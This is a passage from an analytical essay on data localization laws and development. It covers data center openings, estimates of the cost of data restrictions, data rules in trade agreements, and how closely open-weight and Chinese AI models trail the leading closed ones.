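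Farboodi and Veldkamp suggest, as subjects for future work, several policies that might help small firms escape the trap, but they do not show that any would succeed. One is a "big push" of investment, the remedy behind Rosenstein-Rodan's hundred factories. A government could also collect data and share them with firms, or stop data from going to foreign firms.

### Who decides what becomes data

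ITIF and Weber both start with data that already exist. Fisher and Streinz (2021), in *Confronting Data Inequality*, a background paper for the World Bank, point out that someone first has to decide what to record, in what form and for what purpose. The two New York University lawyers call this the "power to datafy" and argue that it belongs mostly to whoever controls the infrastructure that generates, stores, processes and transfers data.

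The map in Accra can illustrate their point. The company records how fast phones move along roads because it wants to attract drivers. Ghana's transport planners might prefer to know where people wait for minibuses or have to walk beside fast traffic. A mirroring law would give the country a copy of the company's records, but the copy would contain only what the company had chosen to record.

Fisher and Streinz think the law often makes this inequality worse. Trade rules that protect the "free flow" of data tend not to address where data accumulate and who benefits, and they can stop a government from localizing data or redistributing control. Privacy law gives rights to individuals but has done little about concentrated control. Fisher and Streinz want countries to remain free to experiment. They also suggest that smaller groups pool their data and bargaining power, demand more openness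 from large companies, and build alternative systems. They do not want governments simply to replace the companies, because a state can also ignore or exploit people with little power.

On Weber's premises, control of infrastructure could result from the feedback loop rather than cause it. Google, for example, won its users before it invested in its own undersea cables, including one along the west coast of Africa. If that is the usual order, a public alternative would go unused unless its applications were as good as Google's. Fisher and Streinz could reply that owning the cables and servers makes it easier to win more users.

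They also divide winners from losers differently. An American driver has little more control than a Ghanaian one over what the map company records, even though the company's best jobs are in the United States. Weber's comparison of countries accounts for the difference in jobs but not for the drivers' shared lack of control.

UNCTAD is closer to Weber because it emphasises what countries are able to do. In 2021 it described a "data-related divide" on top of the older divide in internet access, and said that countries unable to turn data into useful knowledge and business opportunities are at a clear disadvantage. It called for an international framework, and perhaps a new international body, with full participation by developing countries. In *Bloc by Bloc*, Weber expected the major powers to write competing rules, which is a reason to doubt that this will happen. UNCTAD's own description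 of the existing rules as patchy and strongly influenced by those powers fits his forecast.

### Four ways into the value chain

Azmeh, Foster and Abd Rabuh (2021), in *The Rise of the Data Economy and Policy Strategies for Digital Development*, look for a middle course. This is the Oxford paper that placed Weber among the interventionists, but its approach resembles his advice to find a stage of the value chain that a country could realistically enter. It describes four pathways, based on earlier research and eight interviews.

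Indonesia is an example of active localization. It requires companies to store several kinds of data in the country, and some of its start-ups have expanded abroad. Nigeria also adopted localization rules but enforced them poorly, and the authors found little evidence of a wider data industry there. The comparison doesn't show that the rules caused Indonesia's success, because its large home market would have helped its start-ups anyway.

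India has tried to make data easier to share. Its IndiaStack is a set of digital services for identity, payments and documents that new companies can build on. This approach takes advantage of the fact that many companies can use the same data at once, and it does not depend on keeping foreigners out.

Low-paid data processing is another way into the data economy. The paper partly disagrees with Weber and Stanton, who saw labelling as close to a dead end. Established outsourcing firms in India and the Philippines seem to be moving into more valuable work with government support, but the paper reports only limited evidence of this in Africa. Workers may learn more from belonging to a firm with better jobs to move into than from the labelling itself. If so, isolated work through an online platform would teach them little.

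The remaining pathway starts with applications for a particular industry or need. Kenya adopted mobile money early and became a center for financial applications, and Brazilian online shops grew partly by catering to local language and payment habits. The authors call the evidence for such cases more anecdotal.

They also describe a way to attract infrastructure without forcing foreign companies to build it. Nigeria, Ghana and Rwanda developed internet exchange points, where local networks pass traffic to one another without sending it abroad. This reduced costs, and Google then invested in local equipment to store frequently used content. Country X, especially if it is small, might get more from an exchange point than from its localization law.

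Weber's argument most strongly supports the pathway that starts with applications, because a successful local product could start a feedback loop inside the country. A leading foreign firm's advantage should be smallest where local languages and payment habits matter most. But as Azmeh and colleagues warn, large international firms may buy the firms a country has nurtured, and a buyer would also get the users' data.

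## What the evidence shows about localization laws and the gap between countries

Country X's government hoped that one data center would attract other industries, and Weber feared that countries that weren't leading would fall further behind. Neither idea was easy to check when he wrote. By 2026, researchers could examine fifteen years of data center openings, and AI companies had released enough models to show how closely followers keep up with leaders.

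### How many countries restrict data

The number of localization laws depends on what counts as one. In *How Barriers to Cross-Border Data Flows Are Spreading Globally*, a report for ITIF, Cory and Dascoli (2021) found 67 measures in 35 countries in 2017 and 144 in 62 countries in 2021. China had 29 of the 144 and India had 12. Their count includes rules for a single industry, such as payments, and rules that make sending data abroad so slow and risky that firms store it at home instead.

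Kässi and Lehdonvirta cite a much broader count by the legal scholar Graham Greenleaf, who found that 172 countries and autonomous regions had laws restricting or complicating the transfer of personal data abroad as of 2024. Many of these laws only set conditions for a transfer, such as a contract that protects the data once they are abroad.

Kässi and Lehdonvirta grade the laws from 0 to 6. Bangladesh gets 0 because it has no rules on transfers. The European Union gets 4 because personal data may leave only for countries with adequate protection or under approved safeguards. China and Egypt get 6 because a regulator has to approve every transfer. India came second in ITIF's count but gets only 2 here, because the grades cover general privacy laws and leave out industry-specific rules.

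### Large economies get the data centers

Kässi and Lehdonvirta compared data center openings in 195 countries from 2010 to 2024, when 63 countries adopted a law at least as strict as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). If such laws attract data centers, openings should rise in those countries after adoption, relative to countries that had not adopted one by then.

| Countries | Extra openings per year after the law | Standard error | Openings per year before the law |
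|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.83 | 1.25 | 2.31 |
| Larger economies | 1.20 | 0.34 | 3.02 |
| Smaller economies | −0.16 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Larger populations | 1.29 | 0.70 | 3.82 |
| Smaller populations | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Industries closer to consumers | 0.61 | 0.24 | 1.01 |
| Industries further from consumers | 0.58 | 2.06 | 3.45 |

Across all countries, the effect of a localization law probably lies between 1.7 fewer data center openings a year and 3.3 more, which is two standard errors either side of the estimate. The clearest result is for larger economies, which gained about 1.2 openings a year, or 40 percent. In smaller economies, where a data center had opened about once every two years, the law made no measurable difference.

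Kässi and Lehdonvirta also report a stronger response where industries are closer to consumers, and so presumably handle more personal data. The response is stronger in relative terms, because 0.61 buildings is a large addition to an average of 1.01. But the estimate for the other group is almost the same number of buildings and far less precise, so this comparison shows little.

Two checks support the main result. Openings of cryptocurrency centers, which don't depend on personal data, did not rise after the laws. Data center openings also did not fall in neighbouring countries, as they would have if the laws had merely moved data centers across the nearest border.

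The figures for smaller economies may be too pessimistic. The study's property database is best at tracking large companies that publish accounts, and it could easily miss a modest center opened by a local firm in a poor country. The study also counts buildings without considering their size. Its estimate that the adopting countries would have had about 15 percent fewer data centers without the laws rests on the average effect across all countries, which could be zero.

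A larger problem for anyone advising Country X is that the GDPR is not a localization law, since it lets data leave the EU under certain conditions. EU members make up a good part of the group of countries that tightened their rules. Maciel (2026), in *Data and Digital Trade Law*, a report for the International Institute for Sustainable Development, describes how the GDPR's conditions, along with Ireland's low corporate taxes, led many global technology firms to build data centers in Ireland. Ireland has only about five million people, but a data center there can serve the whole EU. Country X would need a similar arrangement with its neighbours to offer companies a market of similar size.

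### More servers, less computing

A country can gain data centers while its firms use less computing. Kässi and Lehdonvirta show how with a small model in which a law forces firms to do a share *s* of their computing at home, where it costs more than abroad:

average price = foreign price + s × (home price − foreign price)

Suppose a unit of computing costs 10 abroad and 15 at home, and a firm buys 100 units, all from abroad. A law that sets *s* at 40 percent raises the average price to 12. If the firm's revenue grows with the square root of the computing it uses, it will buy only 69 units, 28 of them at home. The country's data centers gain 28 units of business, but the firm uses 31 percent less computing. The firm may also have to pay part of the fixed cost of a local data center, and in a small market few customers share that cost.

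This is awkward for a government that wants local firms to make data products, because those firms pay the higher price. Weber's idea of capability involves the people who prepare data, train algorithms and write applications. The study of openings doesn't measure any of these, so even its positive result for large economies doesn't test Country X's larger hope. Kässi and Lehdonvirta add that training the most advanced AI takes specialised chips, and that a country could host ordinary computing domestically but still rely on foreign data centers for advanced computing.

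Maciel makes a similar point about profits, arguing that most of the value in the digital economy goes to whoever owns the platforms, data, algorithms and intellectual property, largely regardless of where the servers are. A foreign company that builds a data center in a country still owns everything inside it. A local center can reduce what the country spends on foreign computing services, and it gives work to builders and power companies. Maciel thinks any further benefit requires other policies, such as competition law.

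### ITIF's estimate of the cost

Cory and Dascoli tried to measure how data restrictions affect the rest of the economy. They scored countries from 0 to 6 on an index of data restrictiveness and estimated that over five years, one extra point reduces output by 7 percent and productivity by 2.9 percent and raises prices by 1.5 percent in industries that use data. For South Africa, whose score rose by 1.3 points between 2013 and 2018, they estimated an output loss of 9.1 percent.

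The index behind these enormous estimated costs hardly measures data laws. Cory and Dascoli built it from the OECD's general indicators of business regulation. Up to 2013 they used administrative barriers to start-ups and the opacity of regulation. For 2018 they had to switch to other indicators, including the complexity of regulatory procedures and how governments deal with interest groups. A country that made it harder to start any kind of business could therefore score as more restrictive about data.

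The rankings are odd as a result. South Africa ranked second in 2018 and Russia only twelfth, although Russia had the third-largest number of localization measures in ITIF's own count. Some of South Africa's apparent increase may also be due to the change in indicators.

Cory and Dascoli then multiplied each country's score by how heavily each industry relies on data, measured by American firms' software spending per worker. This improves the test somewhat, because limits on data should hurt a bank more than a bakery, while general red tape might hurt both equally. But heavy regulation of telecommunications could also hurt the industries that use the most software, even if no law restricted their data. All 28 countries in the test were developed, so the results for South Africa and Indonesia assume that poorer economies respond in the same way. The report also uses "trade" to mean gross output,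 which includes goods that never leave the country.

The report may still be right about the direction of the effect, since Kässi and Lehdonvirta's model also implies higher costs for local firms, but the report's percentages are not a sound basis for policy.

Countries that let data flow freely may still do better with some rules than with none. Maciel cites a 2025 estimate by the OECD and the World Trade Organization (WTO) that world output would be 1.77 percent higher if every country let data move across borders with safeguards. Lower-income economies would gain more than 4 percent. Firms hesitate to send data to a country with no privacy law, so a privacy law can attract business that a ban on transfers would drive away.

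### What trade agreements still allow

Some governments have already promised in trade agreements not to pass a law like Country X's. According to Maciel, 74 of the 477 trade agreements in a University of Lucerne database had provisions on cross-border data flows by September 2025, and 44 had rules on data localization.

The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), whose members include Japan, Mexico and Vietnam, requires governments to let businesses send data abroad. Agreements of this type usually also forbid governments to make local servers a condition of doing business. A typical exception lets a government restrict data transfers for a legitimate public purpose, as long as the restriction goes no further than necessary and isn't a disguised barrier to trade. A privacy law might well pass that test. Import substitution, the argument for localization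 that interests Weber most, would be much harder to defend because it is meant to be a barrier to trade.

The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, which includes China and most of Southeast Asia, has looser rules. A member can decide for itself that its security requires a restriction, and the agreement's formal dispute procedure doesn't cover the chapter on electronic commerce. At the WTO, negotiators left data flows and localization out of a new agreement on electronic commerce because they disagreed. The United States, for years the main promoter of free-flow rules, had withdrawn its support for them. It now restricts transfers of Americans' sensitive data to some countries.

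Governments can also offer incentives instead of making demands. Brazil gives tax breaks and access to renewable energy to large cloud companies that build data centers there. This avoids a ban on data transfers, but a foreign company still owns the data center.

African countries have begun to try an approach closer to Ireland's. The African Continental Free Trade Area adopted a digital trade protocol in 2024 that more than 30 of the world's least developed countries could join. One suggestion in an annex on data transfers is for members to share regional data centers and cloud systems. If only large markets attract data centers, sharing seems more promising than dozens of separate national laws, though it depends on governments trusting one another with their citizens' records.

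### Chinese models follow within months

Weber's larger forecast was about the gap between leaders and followers. He and his co-authors had placed China beside the United States among the fast movers, so a small gap between those two would not show that Kenya can catch up. The comparison can still be used to test whether a company that is ahead in machine learning keeps pulling away from its rivals.

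Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Open-weight models have trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download and run. For each one, Raschka looked for the first publicly available closed model with an equal or better score on an index of several tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. A model from the American company Anthropic had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

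Raschka's figures show no sign that the leaders are steadily pulling away. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. After each release, the lag grows by a day each day until the next one.

Other measures show a wider gap. The research organisation Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, with Chinese models trailing by seven months on average. For open-weight models since January 2026, it puts the average lag at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, which compared models on 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests, in which case Raschka's figure of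 three months could be too low.

A lag measured in time can also hide a growing difference in ability. If models improve twice as fast as before, a follower that stays three months behind is twice as far behind in what its model can do. Companies may also have better models they haven't released. Still, a lag of months is much shorter than one would expect if the loop in Weber's map example were so strong that the leader took almost all new users after a few rounds.

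### Computing power matters more than user data so far

The gap in computing is far larger than the gap in models. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, for Epoch AI. They used satellite images to count the cooling units on its roofs, worked out how much power the machines inside could draw, and combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. They estimated that the site had the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, though the figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

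The comparison covers only single sites, but chip production is also uneven. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expected Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, and attributed much of Huawei's difficulty in catching up to American export controls. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu AI combined.

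According to the newsletter article *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026), Chinese companies stayed so close by using Nvidia chips smuggled into China, Nvidia chips rented in data centers just outside it, and the outputs of American models. Training a model on the outputs of a better one is called distillation. It reverses the flow of data in Weber's loop, because the leader's product supplies its rivals with training data.

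Parekh writes that the American government and AI companies moved to block all three in November 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that China's lag could grow to as much as nine months. If it does, Weber and Stanton's expectation that governments would keep machine learning know-how at home will have proved more accurate than the simple data loop.

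Moonshot's behaviour is also hard to explain if user data matter most. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the company stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it presented Kimi K3 in July 2026, because it had run out of computing capacity. It also planned to release the weights so that other organisations could run the model on their own machines. In Weber's map example, this would be like turning drivers away and then helping other companies collect their position reports. Yet Moonshot's next major model came out 64 days behind the leader, compared with 95 days for Kimi K3. Two releases from one company can't show whether user data matter most, but a shortage of chips held Moonshot back more visibly than a shortage of users.

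User data may become more important. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, identifies an area where closed models could clearly outperform open ones, possibly because their makers can train them directly on user feedback. A company whose model runs on other people's machines would get much less of that feedback.

There may also be a feedback loop driven by revenue, in which a better model attracts more customers, whose payments buy more computing power to train a still better model. Like Weber's loop, this could widen a lead. But data localization would be a poor remedy for it, because a country that kept its citizens' data at home would still lack the chips and the capital. None of these comparisons isolates talent, the other advantage Weber stressed, though Chinese companies could hardly have stayed within months of the leaders without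 very good researchers of their own.

### The countries outside the race

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, only a few countries do much AI development, and the United States and China are far ahead of the rest. Maciel reports that three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, received 65 percent of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025.

Trade figures from UNCTAD, which Maciel also cites, suggest that poorer regions have fallen further behind. Services that firms can deliver online grew from 49 percent of the world's services exports in 2015 to 56 percent, but stayed at around 16 percent in the least developed countries. Over the same period, Africa and Latin America's combined share of exports of information and communications technology services fell from 3.3 to 2.5 percent.

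The two regions could have sold more even as their share fell. If world exports of these services doubled over the same period, the regions' sales rose by about 50 percent. This difference between a country's income and its rank already complicated Weber's argument.

The figures fit his forecast but don't show that machine learning caused the decline. African and Latin American exporters could have lost share because Indian and Irish software firms grew faster. Export shares also don't show whether incomes are converging, since a country can catch up by selling copper or clothes, or fall behind because of debt or drought despite a thriving software industry. A proper test would compare countries that were alike in these respects but had different positions in the machine learning value chain. It would also need more years of widespread AI use than there have been so far.

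### What a downloaded model gives a poor country

A start-up in Accra can download an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and adapt it to local languages without first building its own feedback loop between data and products. The resulting product is a few months behind the best, whereas the reasoning in Weber's 2018 post implied that the gap would keep growing. Data products are nonrival in principle, since one company's use doesn't prevent another's, and in this case the developer has shared its model.

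A Ghanaian hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own machines also avoids the exchange that worried Weber. Unlike the driver in Accra, it imports a data product without exporting any raw data. A strict localization law would do much less harm in that case, because patients' records could stay in the country while doctors used a model close to the frontier.

But the hospital needs machines to run the model. Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips. A smaller model would need less hardware but would usually be less capable. The hospital could instead rent computing power, quite possibly from one of the three American cloud companies, but its records might then have to leave Ghana.

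Downloading a model doesn't teach anyone how to train one. Adapting it is skilled work and could be a better start than labelling photographs, but training, the most expensive stage of the value chain, remains in Beijing or California. Moonshot could also keep its next model closed, in which case Ghanaian firms could go on using the version they had while their competitors abroad moved on to a better one.
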